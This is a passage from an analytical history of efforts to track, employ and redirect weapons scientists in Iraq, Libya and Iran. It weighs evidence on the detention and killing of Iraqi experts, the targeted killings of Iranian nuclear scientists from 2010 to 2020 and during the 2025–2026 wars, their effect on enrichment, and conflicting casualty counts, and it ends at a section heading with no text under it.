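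Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group from early 2004, wrote that scientists who cooperated risked revenge from supporters of the old regime and arrest by the Americans and their allies. Most weapons experts therefore tried not to be found. Nonproliferation officials complained that soldiers had made the first contact with many scientists, which drove some into hiding or abroad. Hunter and Salama report that officials gained scientists' trust more easily when they kept their distance from the military.

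American forces held most of the detained scientists at Camp Cropper, a prison near Baghdad airport. In early 2004, officials there released the body of Mohammad Munim al-Izmerly, a 65-year-old chemistry professor, with a death certificate that listed natural causes. His family asked for an autopsy, which found that he had died of a blunt injury, probably from a blow to the head. The American military did not comment. Rod Barton, an Australian weapons expert who had advised the Iraq Survey Group, said that many prisoners arrived at the camp already beaten, though he had not seen any beatings himself.

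The Americans held Huda Ammash, a microbiologist, for more than two and a half years without charge. They suspected her of helping to restart the biological weapons program in the 1990s, but investigators found no such program. She was also a senior figure in Saddam's Ba'ath Party and number 53 on the American list of the 55 most wanted Iraqis, so her scientific work was not the only reason for holding her. In July 2005 Duelfer and his predecessor, the former UN inspector David Kay, called for the release of eight to ten senior detainees because the search for weapons was over. The Americans released Ammash that December, along with Rihab Taha, who had worked on biological weapons before 1991.

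### How far the expertise had decayed

The Iraq Survey Group concluded in its 2004 report that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that the knowledge behind it had decayed afterward. We would expect this decay from the argument about tacit knowledge.

Saddam had tried to slow the decline. One former scientist at Iraq's atomic energy commission told the Iraq Survey Group that many colleagues were leaving by 1999 because conditions were so poor. From that year Saddam raised salaries and forbade scientists to leave their posts. He could afford the raises because a 1996 agreement let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision. He also met nuclear scientists more often in 2001 and 2002. Like the Moscow center, Iraq was paying weapons experts to stay, but apparently because it hoped to use their knowledge again once the UN lifted its sanctions.

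The finding relies heavily on scientists who had reasons to play down what they could still do, and Duelfer himself thought few of them spoke candidly. The evidence that Iraq had not revived any program is stronger than the evidence of exactly how much skill it had lost.

American officials meanwhile treated these experts as dangerous. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in June 2003 that Iraq's weapons scientists and technicians were the biggest remaining threat from its defunct programs, because another state or a terrorist group might hire them. Kay disagreed. He thought a buyer would do better with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology far more advanced than anything Iraq had possessed. Scott Ritter, another former UN inspector, pointed out that Iraqi scientists had never built efficient or advanced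 weapons.

Kay and Ritter had the better case on nuclear weapons, because a state such as Iran already had more recent experience with centrifuges than the Iraqis did. Their argument is weaker for chemical weapons, which Iraq had made in large amounts and used in war. *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, the White House review of 2004, cites reports that Iran and possibly other countries had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists, but it names nobody who accepted.

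### Jobs in Baghdad

Bolton also testified about a plan to move the scientists into full-time civilian work once investigators had finished questioning them. The jobs would give them an alternative to emigrating and let the United States "keep tabs on" them in Iraq. The plan was modeled on the program for former Soviet scientists.

The State Department announced the program in December 2003. An office in Baghdad was to open within two months and spend $2 million over six months identifying projects. It would then spend up to $20 million on reconstruction work that employed the scientists, such as a water desalination plant. The Washington Times (2003) reported that Richard Boucher, the department's spokesman, thought hundreds of Iraqis might qualify, but that other estimates ran into the thousands. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* reports that Jonathan Tucker, who had written about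 the Soviet biological weapons scientists, estimated that more than a thousand Iraqis had doctorates and weapons training.

By April 2004 the occupation authority projected a budget of $102 million to $113.4 million from 2003 to 2006 to retain and redirect weapons staff. Hunter and Salama found it difficult to trace how much of this money reached scientists.

In January 2005 Boucher said that the program had found work for about 120 scientists, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). They received an American stipend and could keep in touch with colleagues in the United States. These scientists were at most 12 percent of Tucker's thousand, and about 6 percent of the 2,000 people on UNMOVIC's count, which left out the nuclear program. A stipend didn't guarantee a lasting job, as the American programs in Russia had shown.

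Still, the 120 may have included many of the most important experts. The programs had depended on a small core of people, and the inspectors' lists should have made them easier to find than their counterparts in Russia. But nobody published evidence of who the 120 were, or of whether they would have left without the money.

The main problem was safety. People in Baghdad who worked with the occupiers became targets, whereas a scientist in Moscow had been able to take a Western grant with little risk and could be proud of it. Kay blamed the lack of security throughout Iraq for the difficulty of running programs for scientists.

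### The killing and flight of Iraqi academics

The danger extended far beyond weapons experts. A report that led the health ministry to set up a protection committee in May 2005 counted 25 doctors murdered and more than 300 scientists and other specialists abducted over two years. That September, an engineering professor at Baghdad's University of Technology said that at least 58 professors, 150 medical doctors and dozens of scientists had died in targeted killings since April 2003. That month, the ministry of higher education counted 146 murdered professors. The gap between 58 and 146 shows how poor the records were, although even 58 is high for a single profession.

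The victims included teachers of Arabic and history, so a campaign against weapons scientists cannot explain most of the killings. Former inspectors thought attackers targeted people who cooperated with the Americans or the new government. Kay added that kidnappers saw scientists as wealthy. Haroun Muhammad, an Iraqi political analyst in London, blamed Iranian-backed militias, which he said were punishing academics for what they had taught under Saddam. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, doubted that insurgents were behind most of the attacks and asked who would benefit. Each explanation may account for some of the deaths.

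Many academics left the country. At Mustansiriya University in Baghdad, the dean of engineering reported a sharp rise in professors asking for sabbaticals, and some professors feared that a bad grade might anger a student with ties to an armed group. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had led the nuclear program, moved to the United Arab Emirates. Redirection was meant to keep people like him in the country, and Iraq also needed him because he had helped restore its refineries and power supply after the 1991 war.

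David Albright, another former inspector, argued in 2004 that Washington should help scientists leave Iraq instead of trying to keep them there. This would have protected the scientists, and it could also have served nonproliferation if they had gone to countries that did not want their weapons skills. But it would have taken still more engineers away from rebuilding Iraq.

### Libya

In Libya, by contrast, Muammar Gaddafi's government agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and invited inspectors in. British and American officials then designed a redirection program together because they thought Libyan scientists were as vulnerable as the Iraqis to offers from other states. Libya had bought much of its nuclear equipment from Khan's network, so it probably had fewer skilled people to redirect than Iraq did.

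The job programs for Iraqi and Libyan weapons scientists began in very different conditions. Libya had volunteered its weapons programs and inspections there went ahead without incident, while inspectors in Iraq spent years arguing over access. Libyan scientists could also take part with their government's approval and without an insurgency around them. The results are harder to judge, because the Libyan program was still being designed when the White House reviewed the State Department's work in 2004, and there is little public record of the jobs that followed.

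### What tracking people added

Much of what inspectors learned in Iraq came from other methods. By tracing purchases, they identified more than 200 foreign suppliers and discovered that Iraq had bought large amounts of the ingredients for VX, a nerve agent it had hidden. They then searched for records, found some of them, and questioned the scientists. UNMOVIC (2005) concluded from the VX case that only a combination of methods could uncover undeclared work of this kind.

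Experts could explain things that purchase records and photographs did not show, such as what a machine was for or what had happened to a weapon that no longer existed. Lists of experts were also useful because a government that wanted to restart a nuclear program would have to move experienced staff out of their current jobs. An agency that knew where 430 of them worked might notice this before construction began and satellites could detect it.

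The lists and interviews may also have discouraged Iraq from resuming its programs, although their effect cannot be separated from that of cameras, import checks and surprise visits. Kamel and other senior Iraqis said that the inspections as a whole deterred Iraq. Iraq's work on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, supports their claim.

Interviews were least useful for establishing whether Iraq was telling the truth. Scientists correctly denied the claims used to justify the war, but their interviews could not stop it. Inspectors had the legal right to speak to scientists alone but could not protect anyone who agreed.

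The experts had little choice about being on the lists, and they were still at risk after Saddam's rule ended. Kay told CNN in October 2003 that one scientist had been killed immediately after talking to his team, and that another had survived being shot six times.

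## The killings of Iranian scientists from 2007 to 2020

Between January 2010 and November 2020, attackers killed five scientists connected with Iran's nuclear work, and a sixth survived an attack. Most of the evidence links these attacks to Israel, whereas Iraq's weapons experts had been most at risk from their own government and, after 2003, from gunmen in Baghdad. Some counts of the Iranian killings add a physicist who died in 2007, though nobody has established that he was murdered.

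### The Amad Plan and SPND

The Amad Plan was Iran's organized effort to build nuclear weapons, which its leaders scaled down in 2003. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist at the defense ministry, ran it. Iran denies that it ever sought a bomb. Much of what outsiders know about the plan comes from files that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in January 2018, some 110,000 documents according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*

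*Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a paper from the Institute for Science and International Security, uses these files as a main source. The institute is a Washington research group led by David Albright, the former inspector. The paper describes meetings over eight days in August and September 2003, a few months after the American invasion of Iraq, at which senior staff discussed how to shrink the program without losing the ability to restart it. They divided the work into a secret part and an open part that they could explain as something else.

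The institute identifies two of the speakers as Majid Shahriari and Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, who were both killed in the 2010 attacks. Ali-Mohammadi argued that neutron research had no innocent explanation and had to stay secret. He also wanted to record everything the program had done and keep its good staff. Another physicist, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, assured the meeting that staff numbers would not fall. The planners evidently thought documents alone would not be enough to restart the work.

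Fakhrizadeh later headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials), which foreign governments regard as the successor to the Amad Plan. Other veterans of the plan took university posts, where they taught related subjects and could recruit students for secret work.

How much weapons work continued is disputed. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had carried out some further activities up to 2009, but it found no credible sign of any after that. If the agency was right, every confirmed killing came after detectable weapons work had ended.

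### Seven attacks and the evidence against Israel

| Date | Person | Role | Attribution to Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Physicist at Shiraz University, reportedly also at the Isfahan uranium conversion plant | Weak; the cause of death is disputed |
| January 12, 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi | Particle physicist at the University of Tehran and Amad veteran | Fairly strong, though opposition sources blamed Iran's government |
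| November 29, 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University and Amad veteran | Fairly strong |
| November 29, 2010 | Fereydoun Abbasi (survived) | Nuclear physicist at the same university and a senior figure in the Amad Plan | Fairly strong |
| July 23, 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Postgraduate student of electrical engineering who worked at a national security research facility | Fairly strong |
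| January 11, 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Department supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant | Fairly strong |
| November 27, 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Former leader of the Amad Plan and head of SPND | Strong |

Israel did not acknowledge any of these attacks at the time, and news reports differ on whether it denied them. Al Arabiya's *U.S., Iran trade barbs at U.N. nuclear agency meet* reported in September 2011 that Israel had declined to comment, but the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL wrote in January 2012 that both Israel and the United States denied any role.

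The evidence that Israel carried out the attacks of 2010 to 2012 comes mainly from unnamed officials. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly confirmed Israeli involvement, and Western intelligence sources told Time magazine that the Mossad had killed Ahmadi Roshan. An Israeli intelligence source described Rezaeinejad's killing to the German magazine Der Spiegel as the first public operation under the Mossad's new chief. Dan Raviv, who had co-written a history of Israel's intelligence agencies, treated the Mossad's campaign as a fact in CBS News' *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*. These accounts agree, but several may come from the same few people.

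The evidence of Israeli responsibility is stronger for Fakhrizadeh's killing. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told his audience to remember Fakhrizadeh's name when he presented the stolen archive in 2018. In a 2021 television interview, Yossi Cohen, who led the Mossad at the time of the killing, came close to claiming responsibility for it.

The evidence of a killing is weakest for Hosseinpour. Iranian officials blamed fumes from a faulty heater, but his death was not reported for six days. Stratfor, an American private intelligence company, claimed in February 2007 that the Mossad had poisoned him with radiation, citing sources close to Israeli intelligence. In 2014 his sister said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had killed him for refusing to work on enrichment for weapons. An opposition group had arranged her interview, and she said the information came from his widow.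 None of these accounts has solid public evidence.

In the other cases the attackers seem to have chosen people with some link to the program, but their importance varied. Ali-Mohammadi looked like an odd target in 2010, when the public knew him as a theorist of elementary particles. The archive later put him, Shahriari, Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh among the leaders of the Amad Plan. Rezaeinejad was a 35-year-old student, whom the first reports wrongly described as a physics professor. The head of Iran's nuclear program later confirmed Rezaeinejad's connection to it, but Rezaeinejad was presumably easier to replace than people with twenty years of weapons work.

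The attacks also hurt people who had no part in the program. Shahriari's and Abbasi's wives were with them and were injured. Rezaeinejad's wife was wounded in front of the couple's young daughter. The attack on Ali-Mohammadi wounded two others. Israel Hayom's *Iran hints at UN involvement in scientist's killing* reports that the attack on Ahmadi Roshan also hit his driver and a bodyguard.

### Why published totals differ

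Attacks killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012, and Fakhrizadeh's killing brings the total to five. Published totals range from four to ten, mostly because writers treat Hosseinpour and Abbasi differently and stop counting at different dates.

Tobey (2020) counts four deaths since 2007. His essay updates a version he wrote before Ahmadi Roshan died, so his fourth victim is Hosseinpour. The "at least five" that CBS News reported in 2014 fits if Raviv added Hosseinpour to the four killed between 2010 and 2012. Security Council Report (2012), from a research group that follows the Council's work, called Ahmadi Roshan's death the sixth assassination since 2007. That total is six only if it includes both Hosseinpour and Abbasi, who was alive and running Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Al Majalla gives five dead between 2010 and 2012, probably because it also counts Abbasi.

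The Institute for Science and International Security counts six killed before the war of June 2025, which matches the five plus Hosseinpour. Jordan and Whitlark's article, which also appeared as Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, gives the highest total, ten deaths in attacks over the same period, but doesn't list names. The total may include drivers, missile engineers or suspicious deaths after 2020.

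Looser counts that include Hosseinpour make the campaign look longer and steadier than it was. Without him, it ran from January 2010 to January 2012, followed by a single killing almost nine years later.

### Did sanctions lists help the attackers?

Abbasi had been on a UN sanctions list for more than three and a half years when the attackers tried to kill him. The Security Council added him on March 24, 2007, under *Resolution 1747 (2007)*, which tightened measures against Iran's nuclear and missile programs. His entry describes him as a senior defense ministry scientist who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh, whom the Council listed the same day.

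After he recovered, Abbasi became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. In September 2011 he addressed the IAEA's annual conference. According to Tobey, he complained that UN and European Union sanctions documents listed the names and addresses of the murdered scientists, and demanded that the IAEA "clear its name". The following month, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad accused the agency of giving scientists' names to Israel, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) reports that in November Iran's envoy told the agency's director that its latest report had turned the people it named into targets. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, an Iranian diplomat at the UN blamed both the sanctions list and the agency's interviews.

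Iran's charge about the UN list can be checked against the April 2012 version, the UN Security Council's *Individuals and Entities Designated as Subject to the Travel Ban* (2012), which names 43 people. Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh are on it, but the other five men in the table are not. The list gives each person's job but no home address. It includes six people with posts at Natanz, among them the manager of the enrichment facilities, but not Ahmadi Roshan, the man from Natanz whom the attackers killed.

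The UN list therefore cannot have led anyone to most of the victims, and it probably mattered little even for the two men on it. Governments proposed names their intelligence services already knew, so Abbasi's listing was more a result of foreign attention than the cause of it. The attackers also didn't need a secret source to find university staff, since Shahriari, for example, had published research on neutrons under his own name. The European Union had its own lists, however, and the evidence from the UN list doesn't show whether those helped.

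The charge that inspectors passed on scientists' names is harder to test, and Iran has published no evidence for it. The IAEA report of November 2011 cannot explain the attacks of 2010 and July 2011, which came before it. Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*, but the agency inspected Natanz regularly and a supervisor there would probably have met them anyway. Still, the idea was not absurd, since there had been well-founded doubts about whom the UN's inspectors in Iraq answered to.

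Iran could use the accusation whether or not it was true. Tobey warned that killings give a government a reason to withhold the names and refuse the interviews that inspectors need to understand a program. But according to Fakhrizadeh's entry on the UN list, Iran had already refused an IAEA request to interview him. In December 2011 Iran also told the agency that it could not question Asghar Hashemitabar, an explosives specialist. The killings gave Iran a better excuse for an existing policy. Abbasi returned to the theme in September 2012, when he accused the agency of indifference to the deaths (Sahimi 2012, *Atom Chief Slams IAEA, Reports Sabotage; Khamenei*).

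### Why the attacks stopped

CBS News reported in March 2014 that the Obama administration had pressed Israel, with "more than a hint", to end the killings. Its sources also said that Mossad officials had decided the campaign was too dangerous for their best people, whom Iran might capture and hang. Netanyahu reportedly told Mossad to look instead for evidence that Iran was cheating on the interim nuclear agreement it had signed in November 2013 with the United States and five other powers.

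This is the basis for the usual claim that American pressure ended the campaign around 2013. The dates fit only loosely, because the last attack came 22 months before the interim agreement. Fear of capture may have been an earlier reason to stop, since Iran announced in the spring of 2012 that it had arrested 14 alleged members of an Israeli-trained network.

American pressure on Israel may also have begun before the nuclear talks. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) describes how the United States increased pressure on Iran in 2011 and 2012 while holding Israel back from an air attack that could have drawn the United States into a war. When Ahmadi Roshan died during this dispute, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton "categorically" denied any American part in it. The Mossad may therefore have already paused the campaign before the talks, and American pressure during them may have kept it from resuming.

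### What the enrichment figures show

The IAEA reported every few months on the plant at Natanz, so the attacks can be compared with Iran's output. The figures below are rounded. The uranium is low-enriched and in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. The last column gives the total produced up to that date.

| Attack | Next IAEA report | Centrifuges enriching uranium | Total produced (kg) |
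|---|---|---|---|
| Ali-Mohammadi, January 2010 | February 2010 | 3,800 | 2,100 |
| Shahriari and Abbasi, November 2010 | February 2011 | 5,200 | 3,600 |
| Rezaeinejad, July 2011 | September 2011 | 5,900 | 4,500 |
| Ahmadi Roshan, January 2012 | February 2012 | 8,800 | 5,500 |
| None | November 2012 | 9,200 | 7,600 |

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose throughout the campaign, from about 120 kilograms a month for most of 2010 to about 230 a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death. He was the only victim in those years who worked at an enrichment plant. Abbasi, who survived the attack on him, ran the organization responsible for Natanz from 2011 to 2013.

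The clearest fall in the number of centrifuges enriching uranium, from about 4,900 in the middle of 2009 to 3,800 in January 2010, came before the first of these killings. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel developed together, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to Al Majalla, and probably caused much of the drop. Iran replaced the machines within about a year.

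None of this shows how fast Iran's program would have advanced without the killings. Sanctions were also making it hard to buy the special steel and carbon fiber that better centrifuges needed, and foreign agencies were slipping faulty parts into Iran's purchases. If an advanced centrifuge arrived two years late, outsiders could not tell how much of the delay came from missing material, a sabotaged component or an engineer who had quit out of fear.

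Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, nevertheless told the journalist Ronen Bergman that killing scientists had been the most effective way to slow Iran's nuclear program. He argued that this removed experienced people, frightened others into leaving, and forced Iran to spend time hunting for spies, guarding staff and checking equipment for viruses. But Iran would have had to check its equipment after Stuxnet anyway, and Hayden had left the CIA in February 2009, before the first confirmed killing. The Canadian journalist Paul Koring reported in 2012 that the attacks had made it harder to recruit for security research, but there are no public figures on how many people refused or resigned.

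### Why enrichment is a poor measure of weaponization

According to the archive, the known expertise of most of the scientists killed was in weaponization, not uranium enrichment. Weaponization leaves much less for inspectors to see. They could count machines and weigh gas at Natanz, a declared enrichment plant, but work on a weapon's design can take place in an ordinary office or a small laboratory, and the IAEA had no regular way of measuring it.

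Rising enrichment therefore doesn't prove that the killings failed. Output at Natanz would have looked the same whether the killings had destroyed Iran's ability to design a weapon or the victims' deputies had taken over immediately. The loss of a weapons designer would become visible only when Iran tried to build a bomb, and there is no good evidence that it tried in these years.

Other evidence suggests that the loss was limited. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the attacks before 2025 as fairly isolated, disruptive at first but "manageable in the long term" for Iran. The institute takes a harsh view of Iran's program and thinks the 2025 killings did much more damage, so it had no obvious reason to play down the earlier ones. Its biographies support this judgment, since at least nine veterans of the Amad Plan, including Abbasi, survived until Israel killed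 them in June 2025.

Tobey reached a similar view for different reasons. He argues that a weapons program has hundreds of key people, and an attacker must guess whose skills the program will need next. The best-known scientists may have done their most important work years earlier. This was a particular problem in Iran, where the Amad Plan had ended more than six years before the first confirmed killing.

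### Fakhrizadeh's death and the nuclear law

Unlike the earlier victims, Fakhrizadeh had organized the whole weapons effort and still led its successor. If anyone in Iran was hard to replace, he probably was, although Tobey doubts that even General Leslie Groves, who ran the American wartime bomb project, was irreplaceable.

In *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?* (2020), George Perkovich, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the killing was meant mainly to embarrass Iran's government and keep it from reaching an understanding with Joe Biden, rather than to stop a bomb. Biden had just won the American election and hoped to restore the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran had limited enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. President Donald Trump had withdrawn from it in 2018. Perkovich argued that anyone who thinks the motive was mainly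 nonproliferation must believe that Iran had decided to build weapons and that losing one official would change its leader's mind or slow the work significantly. He doubted both.

The timing supports him, since the attack came 24 days after the election and less than eight weeks before Biden took office. But a government could also want to weaken Iran's ability to build a weapon later, even if Iran had not decided to build one. Israel may simply have acted while it had a sympathetic president in Washington. It could have had both motives, and no public document shows how Israeli leaders weighed them.

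Iran's response made diplomacy harder. On December 1, 2020, four days after the killing, its parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 percent and produce at least 120 kilograms of it a year. The 2015 agreement had set a limit of 3.67 percent. The law also required the government to install more advanced centrifuges. If Iran did not get relief from oil and banking sanctions within about two months, the government had to end the extra inspections it had accepted under the agreement. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law because he thought it would hurt the chance of a settlement with Biden.

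Members of parliament had been working on the bill for some weeks before the killing, but the killing made it much harder for Rouhani to resist. Iran had also been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019, and by November 2020 its stock of enriched uranium was about twelve times the permitted size. After the bill became law, Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and cut back the inspectors' access in February.

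In April 2021, days after sabotage at Natanz, Iran started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. By November it had roughly 18 kilograms of this material. That month, according to The Algemeiner's *US Warns Israel Attacks on Iran Nuclear Facilities ‘Counterproductive’* (2021), American officials privately told Israel that attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities were "counterproductive" because they encouraged Iran to speed up, and Israeli officials dismissed the warning. The warning concerned buildings and equipment, but the law of December 2020 is evidence that killing a scientist could also encourage Iran to speed up.

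### Reprisals and false confessions

Iran first responded to the killings with complaints. It wrote to the UN after the attacks of November 2010. In September 2011 its envoy to the IAEA promised that Iran would not retaliate, according to Arab News' *Iran won’t 'retaliate' for nuclear scientist killings* (2011). After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Iran asked the Security Council for a condemnation but did not get one.

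In February 2012, a bomb in New Delhi injured the wife of an Israeli diplomat. Police in Georgia found another device on an Israeli embassy car before it went off, and Iranian suspects in Bangkok set off explosives by accident. Iran denied involvement. Time magazine later described up to 20 hastily organized, unsuccessful Iranian attempts on Israeli diplomatic missions. In July, a bomb in the Bulgarian resort of Burgas killed five Israeli tourists and their driver. Bulgaria blamed Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. It is unclear whether the scientists' deaths were the motive, because Hezbollah had its own reasons for revenge.

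The people punished most heavily were inside Iran. In January 2011 the government said it had arrested ten Iranians over Ali-Mohammadi's murder. One of them, Majid Jamali Fashi, confessed on state television that the Mossad had trained him near Tel Aviv, and Iran executed him in May 2012. State television then broadcast a documentary, *Terror Club*, in which twelve suspects confessed to taking part in the attacks of 2010 to 2012.

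At least one of those confessions was false. Maziar Ebrahimi, whom Iranian media had presented as one of the killers, was later cleared and left the country. In 2019 he told the BBC that interrogators had tortured him until he agreed to say he was a spy. His case casts doubt on the other confessions in the program, including the detailed ones. But Western intelligence officials told Time that Iran had broken up two real Mossad networks, and they considered Fashi's confession genuine. Some of the people Iran arrested may therefore have helped the attackers, but the televised confessions alone can't show which ones.

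Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and the historian Abbas Milani called for an end to the killings in an appeal introduced by CISAC's *Hecker & Milani*. They point out that Iran's own government has also intimidated and imprisoned its nuclear scientists. The search for collaborators added to that danger and reached academics outside the nuclear field. In 2017 an Iranian court sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, a specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, to death for allegedly giving the Mossad information about Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari. He denied it and said his televised confession had been forced.

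## The killings of Iranian scientists in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In twelve days of June 2025, Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists than all earlier attacks had, and this time it published their names. Its aircraft began bombing Iran on June 13, and most of the scientists died in the first hours. The United States joined the war and bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The killings continued in a second, longer war that began on February 28, 2026, and the victims included people whom few Iranians outside their own universities had heard of.

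### What changed in June 2025

In the article that Georgia Tech republished, Jordan and Whitlark contrast the new campaign with older ones, in which states usually targeted one scientist at a time and in secret. Israel killed many at once while bombing nuclear facilities, air defenses and energy infrastructure, and it immediately took responsibility and stated its purpose. Its military called the killings "a significant blow to the regime's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction".

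During the attacks of 2010 to 2012, Iran had only low-enriched uranium, so a lack of weapons-grade uranium would have delayed a bomb however well its designers worked. By October 2023, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Weaponization had become the slower step, so delaying it could now delay the bomb. This gave Israel a stronger reason to kill weapons designers than it had in 2010.

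The progress of the weaponization work is less clear. The same article reports that until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies saw no sign of the key activities needed for a testable device, and it argues that Iran then quietly moved closer to one. Al Majalla writes that scientists connected with SPND made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutions in 2024 to seek laser technology that could help check a weapon design without a nuclear test. But The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) notes that the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program when the bombing began. Iran seems to have been shortening the time it would need for a bomb without having decided to build one.

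### The eleven names on Israel's list

The Israeli military listed eleven dead men as senior scientists in Iran's nuclear project. Their average age was 60. In a study published on July 15, 2025, the Institute for Science and International Security identified nine as veterans of the Amad Plan and found that all eleven had worked at SPND or had ties to it, six of them as senior managers.

Their skills lay mostly in weaponization. Six knew about explosives or how to set them off precisely. Four were experts in the neutron source that starts a bomb's chain reaction, four in measuring tests of weapon parts, and at least three in computer simulation. Several had more than one of these skills. Only two had worked on the theory of centrifuges, so their deaths would hardly have slowed enrichment.

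Ten of the eleven held university posts, five of them as professors at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, who had helped plan how to shrink the Amad Plan in 2003, was president of the Islamic Azad University system. In 2016 its central Tehran branch signed an agreement with an institute that shared SPND's address and telephone numbers, partly to recruit postgraduate students for the institute. Some of the dead men had been training possible successors for twenty years. Fereydoun Abbasi, the former head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization who had survived the attack of 2010, supervised many master's and doctoral theses.

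At least three of the eleven earned doctorates in Moscow: Tehranchi in 1997, Abdolhamid Minouchehr in 1998 and Ali Bakouei in 2004. All three finished after the Moscow science center opened. Their degrees were in physics and engineering, and there is no evidence that they studied weapons in Russia, but their cases are a clear example of brain drain through training. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet explosives specialist, trained a fourth man, Saeed Borji, in about 2000. Most of the others earned their doctorates in Iran.

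The evidence of weapons work is stronger for some of these men than for others. Files that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 record the part that Abbasi, Tehranchi and several others played in the Amad Plan, and the United States had sanctioned seven of the eleven. The claims that Bakouei, Minouchehr, Ahmadreza Zolfaghari and Amir Hossein Feghhi worked on weapons come largely from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington group that favors a hard line on Iran and relied on unnamed Western officials.

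Iranians described some of the dead differently. Feghhi was a leading specialist in radioactive medicines and had explained their use against cancer on state television in 2022, according to Avaz. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber was also killed, and his brother said that the scientists had taken no part in military work and that the IAEA had supervised their projects. This is hard to believe of Seddighi Saber, whom the United States had sanctioned a month earlier as the head of an SPND group working on explosives. Both descriptions of Feghhi could be true, since a nuclear physicist can work on both medicines and weapons.

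Eight of the eleven scientists were about 59 or older, and the other three were between about 47 and 51. Israel killed people with decades of experience, some of it from the only period when Iran is known to have run a full weapons program. But Iran would have had to replace most of them within about ten years anyway, and it had probably begun to prepare for that.

### Why the totals run from 9 to more than 30

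Published counts of the scientists killed rose throughout the summer of 2025. The foundation named nine on June 14, the second day of the war. News agencies soon reported at least 14, and *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack*, an Associated Press report published by Arab News, attributes that figure to Israel. In August, *Iran Sends Surviving Nuclear Scientists into Hiding* (Swan and Nuki, 2025), an article in The Telegraph, reported that Israel had killed more than 30 researchers.

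| Total | When | Source | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | June 14 | Foundation for Defense of Democracies | Named scientists who died in the opening attacks |
| 11 | By the end of the war | Israel's military | Those it called senior scientists in the nuclear project |
| At least 14 | Second half of June | Arab News and other outlets | Nuclear scientists, as a minimum |
| 19 | July 15 | Institute for Science and International Security | The Israeli list and eight more people named in Iranian media |
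| More than 30 | August 9 | Swan and Nuki | "Researchers" |

Some of the rise reflects later deaths and late announcements. Seddighi Saber survived an attack on the first day, but Israel killed him a few hours before the ceasefire in an attack that reportedly also killed 15 others, including relatives, according to Ynetnews' *Iran’s atomic bomb hope*. Iranian state media confirmed the death of Isar Tabatabai Ghomsheh, a nuclear engineer, on June 21. A university announced the death of Soleiman Soleimani, a chemical engineer, only after the fighting had stopped, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Confirms Nuclear Scientist’s Death Days After Ceasefire*.

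The rest of the difference comes from who counts as a nuclear scientist. The institute found no link to SPND or the Amad Plan for any of the eight people it added to the Israeli list, though it had little information about them. One was an antenna specialist, and Soleimani had worked on turbine blades. Four of the eight are especially doubtful:

- Majid Tajan Jari, an artificial intelligence researcher, died after an explosion in a building across from his home and may not have been a target.
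- Tahereh Taheri, who had a doctorate in chemical engineering, was the wife of Asghar Hashemitabar, a man on the Israeli list who was apparently the target.
- The name Zakerian Amiri may belong to an expert on international relations or to a 33-year-old engineer, and the institute could not settle which.
- Ali Bekai Karimi has a name so close to that of Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, on the Israeli list, that the study may have counted one man twice.

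Without these four the total is 15, close to the news agencies' figure, although the two counts may not cover the same people. The total of more than 30 is the hardest to assess, because Avaz and the other outlets that relayed it do not say who the extra people were. It may include missile engineers, military researchers and university staff. A cautious reading is that Israel killed eleven people it had singled out as senior weapons scientists and at least a few others with technical backgrounds.

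### The case that this loss is different

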